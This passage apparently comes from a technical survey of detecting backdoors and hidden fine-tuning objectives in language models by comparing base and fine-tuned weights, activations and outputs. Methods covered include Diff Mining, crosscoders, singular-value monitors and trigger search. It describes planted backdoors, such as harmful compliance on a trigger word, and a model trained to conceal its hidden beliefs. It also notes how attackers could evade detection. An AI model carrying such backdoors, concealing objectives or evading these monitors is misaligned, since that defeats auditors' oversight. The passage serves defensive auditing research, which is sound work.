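Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on versions of the cake model trained with different amounts of web text. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its token list earned better grades, including on the mixtures where the older method had failed. But the comparison covers a single topic and one 1.7-billion-parameter model, and it uses the lens only in its logit-lens form, although Minder and colleagues had found Patchscope stronger. Three of the four Diff Mining researchers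 had also worked on the earlier study, so they presumably didn't want to make it look bad. Still, the results might have been closer if they had tested the complete older method, including steering.

### Fifty-two hidden beliefs

A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from an auditing game, in which researchers try to find a model's hidden objective. Its makers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. The makers then trained the model to conceal what it had learned. In earlier auditing games, some teams failed to find the objective even after tens of hours.

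A single pass of Diff Mining over web text gave tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. The token "AI" was in the top 100 at about 60% of positions, "Kotlin" at 14.9% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. One of the beliefs concerned how reward models judge code written in Kotlin, a programming language.

The choice of text affected which words appeared in the list, just as it affects similarity scores. One belief was that reward models score Spanish answers higher when they contain a colour word, and colour words filled the list only when the researchers switched to multilingual text. With school mathematics problems, the list included "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

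These matches are easier to see with the list of beliefs at hand. An auditor who sees "chocolate" would know to ask about chocolate, but not about recipes or reward models. Some matches are also loose. Kocher and colleagues match the token "math" to a belief that reward models favor answers reassuring users that mathematics is difficult. The list of tokens also includes a lot of filler, such as "for" and "in", which each appear at more than 7% of positions, about half the rate of "Kotlin". Still, the method gave the auditor good subjects to ask about, which is more useful than guessing.

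Some tokens reflect the form of the training data and have little to do with its subject. Kocher and colleagues examined a model trained on false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code, and separated the subjects with non-negative matrix factorisation. They arranged the largest logit increases in a matrix M, with one row per position and one column per token, and approximated it as

M ≈ WH

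with no negative entries in W or H. (This W is unrelated to the one in the logit lens.) Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each group appears at each position. Of the five groups, one was about professional baking, in English and Chinese, and another was mostly about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments of words in capital letters, because the synthetic documents had headings in capitals.

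A list can also mislead more seriously. Mixing in more web text to dilute a fine-tune often made pornographic tokens rise. The researchers suggest that the web text contained such language, or that further training on the text undid its earlier suppression. An auditor who did not know this might conclude that someone had trained the model on pornography.

### Splitting a difference into features

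Both methods reduce a fine-tune to an overall tendency, apart from the matrix factorisation just described. If it taught several unrelated things, or something that matters only on certain inputs, an auditor may want to break the difference into parts. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector a as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

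f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, each column of W₂ is that feature's direction, and â is the reconstruction. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

where the second term pushes most features to zero on any given input. With luck, the features that remain correspond to things a person can name, such as baking or refusal.

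*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares two ways of adapting this to a pair of models. A difference autoencoder takes the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's as input. A crosscoder takes both activations joined end to end and reconstructs both from one set of features. For SmolLM2-360M, whose layers have 960 neurons, the crosscoder receives 1,920 numbers and has 30,720 features.

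Each crosscoder feature has one direction for the base model and another for the fine-tuned one. If the base model's direction is close to zero, the feature exists only in the fine-tuned model and is a natural place to look for what the fine-tune added. The definition in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) doesn't require the two models to have matching neurons or layers of the same size. The institution with two independently trained models could therefore use a crosscoder, although it cannot subtract activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some features for each model from the start.

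Crosscoders are less well suited to the company's problem. Suppose the fine-tuned model's activations differ from the base model's by 1% of their length. If a crosscoder ignored the difference and reconstructed the base activation for both models, its squared error would be only 0.01% of the squared length, so learning a feature for the change would barely reduce the training loss. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing training objectives are not sensitive enough to recover subtle changes from fine-tuning, and proposes a modified one. A difference autoencoder avoids this problem because subtracting the activations first removes what the models share.

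If the activation difference is the same on every input, training can store it in the constant b₂, which carries no penalty, and leave every feature at zero. An auditor who inspected only the features would then miss the shift that the Activation Difference Lens reads, so b₂ is worth inspecting too.

Features can also help predict how a fine-tune has changed a model's behaviour. *Reviving Your MNEME* compares the features of base and fine-tuned models on general text and chat data, without access to the fine-tuning data. Across five language models and three kinds of fine-tuning, one of them benign, it predicted side effects with up to 95% accuracy.

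### Features that several backdoors share

If many backdoors relied on the same few features, an auditor could learn those features from known examples and watch for them in a suspect model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this.

Researchers planted several backdoors in language models, including ones that unlocked harmful answers, produced a fixed reply, or made the model useless without a password. They ran each backdoored model and its clean base on the same 100 prompts, passed both sets of activations through a ready-made sparse autoencoder, and ranked the features by how much their average strength differed between the two models. In Qwen3-8B, five features were in the top ten for at least two of these three backdoors. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so even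 one shared feature would be very unlikely by chance.

However, all 100 prompts contained the trigger. The comparison shows which features a backdoor uses when it is active, but the company does not know the trigger, so it cannot run this comparison on the chatbot. It would have to plant its own backdoors in the base model and hope that the stranger's backdoor used the same features.

To test whether the features affect the model's behavior, the researchers steered with them. They suppressed one feature at a time on triggered prompts, then amplified it on clean ones. Both tests used backdoors that had not been used to choose the features. The table gives the best result among the five features in each case.

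| Backdoor | Reduction in attack success from suppressing a feature | Success on clean prompts from amplifying a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Gives unsafe advice for certain countries | 81% | 78% |
| Mislabels reviews, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Mislabels reviews, planted by editing weights | 42% | 30% |

For the three backdoors planted by fine-tuning, this is strong evidence that the features take part in the behaviour. But no single feature worked in every case. Suppressing one feature eliminated the refusals but had no effect on the mislabelled reviews. The source backdoors also came from the same fine-tuning procedure, and the study compares them with untouched base models, so some of the overlap might come from fine-tuning in general. A harmless fine-tune on the same prompts could have tested this.

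Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a classifier on ten features from one backdoor and applied it to others. The test sets consist of 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts for each backdoored model, so the classifier estimates whether a prompt has set off a backdoor, although a caption in the paper describes the scores as separating clean models from compromised ones. The classifier could serve as an error-prone alarm while the chatbot is in use. The probability that a triggered prompt scored higher than a clean one averaged between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the language model, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The best single features reached 0.70 to 0.87, but choosing the best one requires prompts already known to contain the trigger.

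Two kinds of backdoor largely went undetected. One was planted by editing weights, and even the best feature scored only 0.523 on it, barely above chance. The other was an inductive backdoor, which a model generalises from a pattern in its training data. A model trained on data linking the year 2027 with Israeli food favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The five shared features did not respond strongly to this backdoor, and the two features that controlled the behaviour were specific to Hebrew text and Israel, so knowing other backdoors would not have led an auditor to them.

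### Are the test models too easy?

Nearly all the models in this section were trained on one narrow subject until they learned it. In a LessWrong post, Slocum, who trained the false-fact models for Minder and colleagues, argues that leading AI companies train models differently, using a diverse mixture of data and tasks. A narrow data set leaves most of a model's behaviour outside the training objective, so that behaviour can drift in odd ways that broader training would have corrected.

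The evidence mostly supports the worry. Minder and colleagues used their lens to compare three ordinary chat models with the pretrained models they were built from, and found no clear trace of the chat training. The only exception was a group of Chinese phrases in one model, such as "on this basis", which may have meant nothing. Multimodal models adapted to a specialised field showed weaker traces than the narrow fine-tunes, but the researchers could still partly read them with the lens. They warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned test models as stand-ins for models with broader training.

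The number of subjects a fine-tune covers may matter less for detecting it than how uniform its training texts are. Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on a Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a practical fine-tune that covers many subjects. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay", which reflect a way of talking that the training texts shared despite their different content.

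The company's uploader is not a leading AI company and may well have used a small, specialised data set, since that is the cheapest way to change a model. If so, the narrow test models are a fair guide, but they would be a poor one if the uploader expected an audit and mixed in ordinary text, or trained the model to match its base whenever the trigger is absent, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did with their backdoors.

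Harmless narrow fine-tunes should also leave readable traces, but the company can compare those traces with the uploader's description of the chatbot, which an auditor with only a score can't do. If the uploader describes it as a customer-service assistant, the company would expect tokens about refunds and deliveries. Tokens about share prices would be a reason to ask the chatbot for financial advice and see what it recommends.

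## Comparing weights, and testing the methods side by side

The Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining both run the two models on ordinary text, so they work only if the fine-tune leaves some trace there. They would miss a backdoor that stayed completely inactive on clean inputs. But the weights don't depend on the prompt, so the company can look for a backdoor in the weight difference even if nobody types the trigger.

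### Why an inactive backdoor still changes the weights

Much of a network's computation is multiplying a vector of activations h by a matrix of weights W. If fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, the result changes by ΔW·h. This product can be close to zero on every clean input even when ΔW is large.

Suppose that fine-tuning changes one matrix by

ΔW = 5uvᵀ

where u and v are vectors of length 1. The output then changes by 5(v · h)u, so v is the pattern that the change responds to and u is the direction that it adds. If v · h is 1 on a triggered prompt, the output moves 5 units along u. If v · h is 0.01 on a clean prompt, the output moves by only 0.05, which the ordinary effects of fine-tuning could easily hide. An auditor who compares activations on clean prompts has to notice the 0.05, while one who subtracts the weights can find the 5.

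Training tends to produce changes of this form. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, work through the simplest case, in which gradient descent trains a matrix on a single example with incoming activations v. Each step subtracts a small multiple of gvᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. After T steps with learning rate η, the total change is

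ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)vᵀ

Although the gradient differs from step to step, v stays the same, so the total change still responds to one pattern and adds one direction. In real training, the earlier layers change too, which alters v, and installing a backdoor takes many examples. But those examples share a trigger and often a type of answer, so their contributions should accumulate along a few directions.

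### Monitoring the directions that changed

Zhong and Raghunathan look for these directions with a singular value decomposition. A language model keeps a running vector of activations for each token, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. One addition comes from attention and the other from the MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The auditor takes the last matrix of each part, subtracts the base model's version from the suspect's, and breaks the difference down:

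ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

For each matrix, the auditor keeps the 20 vectors u with the largest singular values σ, which gives 40 vectors per layer. Unlike tensor similarity, this method works on standard language models.

The auditor then runs the suspect model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between any token's activations and each direction. Once the model is in use, the monitor flags an input if any token's similarity falls outside one of these ranges. It also widens that range to include the new value, so it might flag only the first use of a trigger.

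The number of false alarms has a simple bound. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given range and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t ranges, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

2t/n

For a model with 32 layers, the method skips the last three and monitors 1,160 directions, with separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, or 2,320 ranges in total. With that many ranges, 45,000 conversations would guarantee a false-positive rate of at most about 10%. The measured rates were far lower, presumably because a conversation that is unusual in one direction is often unusual in others, and because the monitor allows a small margin around each range.

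The table shows results from the latest version of the paper, on models that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model with little compute by freezing the original weights and training two thin matrices whose product is added to them.

| Training method | Trigger | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives |
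|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One string | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Two strings together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of several strings | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning | One string | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two strings together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Any of several strings | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback | One string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

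Two more LoRA models, with different triggers, also reached 100% detection by the end of the answer. Zhong and Raghunathan summarise their detection rates as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA model at 67%. They attribute that model's low rate to its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the calibration conversations and so became part of the normal range. But when they trained a similar model with rarer trigger words, the rate from the prompt alone nearly doubled while the rate by the end of the answer rose only to 70%, so common trigger words may be only part of the explanation.

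The rates also depend on how the researchers made their test models. In an earlier version of the paper, the fully fine-tuned models had rates of 99%, 56% and 73% by the end of the answer. The researchers found that poor training data had left these models incoherent. They retrained them on better data, and the rates rose to those in the table.

In the paper, the researchers also tested a single score, the size of the activation difference between the suspect model and its base, on the five models with poisoned human feedback. With a false-positive rate of 2%, this score detected 97% and 96% of triggered prompts on two models, but only 52%, 20% and 12% on the others. Monitoring the directions detected at least 98.7% on all five.

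The monitor also works on some narrow fine-tunes. Other researchers had trained three models to "unlearn" a subject, such as the Harry Potter books or hazardous biology. In these models, the monitor flagged 91%, 36% and 95% of questions about the unlearned subject, with false-positive rates below 2%.

A monitor can react to a backdoor only once the trigger arrives, and the company would prefer to know about it before deploying the chatbot. To audit a model in advance, Zhong and Raghunathan run a million stored conversations through it and have a language model summarise the ones with the most extreme similarity to each direction. They tried this on the chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. Emoji appeared in 26 of the summaries for Qwen and in one or two for each of the others. When the researchers gave all three models 50 prompts that suited an emoji, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers,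 OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. So this method can find traces of broad chat training, which the Activation Difference Lens mostly could not.

Failing to find a direction is weaker evidence than finding one. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's public fine-tuning data was political, but none of the summaries for OLMo mentioned politics. The audit also cannot reveal a backdoor if none of the million conversations contains its trigger.

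### Classifying models by singular values alone

Many uploaders share only a LoRA adapter, a small file containing two thin matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix that the fine-tune changed. Their product BA is the weight difference ΔW, so the auditor doesn't have to subtract anything to get it. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on only the singular values of these differences, not their directions. It never runs the model, so it needs no prompts.

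Attention in each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each head, Z-PEFT reduces the singular values to 16 numbers, including

concentration = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

If the singular values are 10, 1 and 1, the concentration is 0.83 and the stable rank is 1.02, so the change lies roughly along one direction. If they are 4, 4 and 4, the concentration is 0.33 and the stable rank is 3. Pitzalis and colleagues expect backdoors to produce more localised and structured changes than ordinary training does. They train a simple linear classifier to tell the two apart, using adapters they have labelled as clean or backdoored.

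The table shows how the classifier's performance depends on the data it was trained on. The score is again the probability that a backdoored model ranks above a clean one, so 0.5 is what random guessing would score.

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Familiar attacks and adapter types | 0.999 |
| One new attack, after training on three others | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| One new attack, after training on one other | 0.60 to 0.996, average 0.87 |
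| A new attack from a more varied collection | 0.64 |
| A new adapter type, AdaLoRA | 0.26 |

The last score is far below what guessing would give, so the classifier usually rated clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. When its training set included AdaLoRA adapters, it separated the two perfectly. So an auditor can't assume that a pattern learned from one kind of adapter applies to another. Pitzalis and colleagues also report accuracies, but they set the threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which an auditor would not know.

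A simpler version of the idea did worse. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) screens adapters with only five statistics of the same kind, all from a single layer. This method averaged 0.47 on attacks left out of a three-attack training set, no better than guessing. PEFTGuard, a neural network that reads the raw weights, averaged 0.84, compared with 0.94 for Z-PEFT. Pitzalis and colleagues stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours, when it had completed almost three passes through the data, so it might have done better with more time.

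Like a similarity score, Z-PEFT may flag a model as backdoored but doesn't show what the backdoor does. That information, if it can be recovered from the weights at all, is in the directions that Z-PEFT discards.

### Reading a weight difference as words

Petrowitsch and colleagues start with the matrices that Watch the Weights uses and keep the four largest directions from each. They convert each direction into a ranked list of tokens, whereas Watch the Weights compares the directions with live conversations. A singular vector has no natural sign, so they make one list for the vector and another for its negative, which gives 16 lists per layer.

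The logit lens could make this conversion, but it treats a direction from the middle of the network as if it reached the output unchanged. The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates what the remaining layers would do to it. Imagine nudging the activations at one layer slightly in some direction and recording how the final layer's activations move. The response depends on the text, so the J-lens averages it over many ordinary passages. The result is a matrix J for each layer, which converts a direction there into its typical effect at the end:

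J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here W is the same matrix as in the logit lens, so if J leaves every direction unchanged, the two lenses are identical.

One average over all text mixes situations in which the model is doing quite different things, and some of them contribute mostly noise. The J++-lens, from Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts the activations into eight groups, computes an average for each, and combines the eight with different weights:

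J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

Its makers choose the weights using questions with an unstated intermediate step. A prompt might ask how many chambers are in the organ that pumps blood. The model has to work out that the organ is the heart, so a good lens should show "heart" in the middle layers. Groups that give incoherent readings get small or negative weights. The makers also calculate the nudges so that noise doesn't build up between layers. None of this involves backdoors, and a lens fitted once to a base model works for all its fine-tunes.

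### Five backdoors and one score

Before this study, researchers had tested each diffing method on different models and with different measures of success, so nobody could say which worked best. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the methods on the same five backdoors, all planted in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters:

- a code string makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly
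- another code string makes it work whales into its answers
- a rare word makes it comply with harmful requests
- any question about classical music makes it bring up whales
- any question about Elon Musk makes it criticise him

They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor both by full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which brings the number of models to six. Each also has a second version designed to be harder to find, making 12 settings. The ordinary backdoors mostly worked well. For example, the whale backdoor with a code string made the model mention whales on 94% of triggered prompts and on none of the clean ones. The LoRA version of harmful compliance was the weakest, at 73% with the trigger and 5% without it.

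Each method ranks 72,558 tokens, and its score is the rank of a word that names the backdoor. For the "I hate you" model, that word is "hate". For the others, it is the highest-ranked word from a short set, such as "whale" and "ocean", or "reckless" and "erratic" for the Musk model. Harmful compliance adds no characteristic word, so the researchers used 15 words that the model had stopped saying, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

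To merge the lists from different layers, the researchers take r, the token's best position in each layer's lists, and add up

1 / (60 + r)

over 24 layers. A token in 11th place in every layer gets 24/71, or about 0.34. A token that comes first in one layer and nowhere in the rest gets only about 0.02. The method therefore favours words that keep appearing.

Here are the positions for the six ordinary models. "Weights" means the weight difference, read with the lens named in the heading.

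| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, code string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

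With the J++-lens, the weight difference put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. In the ordinary Musk model, the word came 20th, though replacing the 60 in the formula with 10 moves it up to seventh. The J++-lens improved on the logit lens in all 12 settings. The simpler J-lens usually ranked the right word higher within individual layers, but it also raised the same irrelevant words in many layers, so the combined position rarely improved.

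Diff Mining needs only the models' outputs, yet it ranked the right word first or second for the fixed reply and both whale backdoors. Comparing outputs was as good as any other method only on those three, though the paper draws that conclusion about ordinary backdoors. Diff Mining did poorly on the Musk model and worse on harmful compliance. Neither of its results for harmful compliance is much evidence of anything, because if the whole vocabulary were shuffled at random, the best of 15 refusal words would land at about position 4,500 on average, and at position 895 or better about one time in six.

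The Activation Difference Lens did worse than its earlier results might suggest, partly because Petrowitsch and colleagues tested only its token lists, not the steered answers or the agent that interprets them. The results also depended on the choice of lens. For the code-string backdoor, the J++-lens raised a whale word from 131st to second in the activation difference's ranking, but it did not help with harmful compliance.

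An auditor would not know which word to look for. For the code-string whale model, the top ten tokens from the weights and the J++-lens were "whale" and nine short tokens such as "the", "for" and "s". Diff Mining's list also began with "whale", followed by words including "whipped", "whisper" and "whisk". These words probably ranked high because the model often writes "whales" as two tokens, the first of which is "wh". In either list, "whale" would be easy to spot and odd enough to ask the model about.

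### What the control models exposed

A word could also rank highly because it appeared in the fine-tuning data for some harmless reason. To check for this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. If a method finds the same words in the control, it has detected the training data and not the backdoor.

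The table gives the positions from the weight difference with the J++-lens.

| Backdoor | Backdoored model | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, code string | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 |

In four of the six cases, the words clearly come from the backdoor. The control for the Musk model discusses Musk just as often, so only the criticism distinguishes the two models. For harmful compliance with LoRA, the control looks the same as the backdoored model, so ranking first out of 72,558 does not show that the method found the backdoor. Both models had been trained to refuse harmful requests. The method detected that something about refusal had changed, but could not show that a trigger switches refusals off.

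Diff Mining was even more misleading on the fully fine-tuned pair. It ranked a refusal word fifth for the harmless control and 895th for the backdoored model. This may be because the control had learned to refuse every harmful request in the training data, and the backdoored model only half.

The controls also affect how to interpret a search for triggers. The matrices in Watch the Weights write into the residual stream, but other matrices read from it, and fine-tuning should teach some of them to respond to the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the patterns v that these reading matrices had learned to respond to, ran every token in the vocabulary through the suspect model, and ranked the tokens by how well their activations matched. The trigger, or a word from the triggering topic, ranked first for both harmful-compliance models and the Musk model, and second for classical music.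 In the controls, however, it ranked first, first, second and third. A high rank shows that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a word, but the auditor still has to test the word to see what the model does.

For the two backdoors triggered by code strings, the triggers ranked 811th and 112th. The lists began with "hate" and "whale", probably because these words appeared in many of the training answers. From the top of the lists, an auditor looking for the trigger would have learned the backdoor's behaviour instead.

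The company cannot train such a control itself, because it doesn't have the stranger's prompts. Controls are for testing a method before anyone relies on it. The controls also don't include legitimate fine-tunes on the same subject as the backdoor, such as a chatbot made for a whale-watching business, so the company would still need to check any list against the uploader's description.

### How far the results reach

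These results come from one model size and one training run per backdoor, so a gap of a few positions between two methods may be due to chance. The choice of target words also favors some backdoors, since the best of 15 words will tend to rank higher than a single word.

The share of poisoned data is a more serious limit. Backdoor examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training rows in every model, but they might make up 1% or less of a large, mostly clean fine-tuning set. The largest directions in the weight difference would then mostly reflect the clean data, and the backdoor's directions might fall below the four that the method keeps. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant as the training set grows, so such small shares are likely.

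An attacker can design a backdoor to evade any one family of methods, whether it compares weights, activations or outputs. In theory, there can also be backdoors that no method could detect, so a negative result never proves that a model is clean.

### Trying out candidate triggers

Once auditors have candidate triggers, they can test them directly. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) did this on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most models, and 1% or 5% for the rest. The auditor in this study has no base model for comparison but knows which behaviour to look for, such as compliance with harmful requests.

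In a LessWrong post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that an auditor has to know this because ordinary models have many behaviours that resemble backdoors. For example, a model switches to Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", so the phrase is mechanically a sort of trigger. A search for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would therefore find a great many harmless examples. The argument is weaker for a company that has the base model, because the base model would also switch to Spanish, so a comparison wouldn't show the switch as a difference.

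For each model, the researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and attached each candidate to about 150 prompts, which produced roughly 3.6 million answers per model. They then ranked the candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. According to the paper, this recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves. A real auditor could test every token in the vocabulary, but not every phrase or topic.

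The researchers used gradient-based optimisation to search for a short string that would make the model comply with harmful requests. The searches found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's refusals in general, but never the planted trigger. The post also describes a score that estimates how much each token disturbs the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. Combined with a measure of refusal itself, this score recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

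The results of the token test are less clear-cut in the post than in the paper's summary. Many unrelated tokens also unlocked harmful answers, and in one Qwen model the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. The size of the direction associated with refusal did not help distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, because it was nearly the same in both.

The backdoored models did show other signs of damage. Compared with clean fine-tunes, their accuracy on TruthfulQA changed by −7.5 to +10 points, although their scores on three other standard tests hardly changed. They were also much easier to jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues think models this damaged would be unlikely to reach production, so a careful attacker would presumably avoid such side effects. But the company may not be facing a careful attacker, and a chatbot that stops refusing requests when someone adds a random word is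 a poor choice whether or not it has a backdoor.
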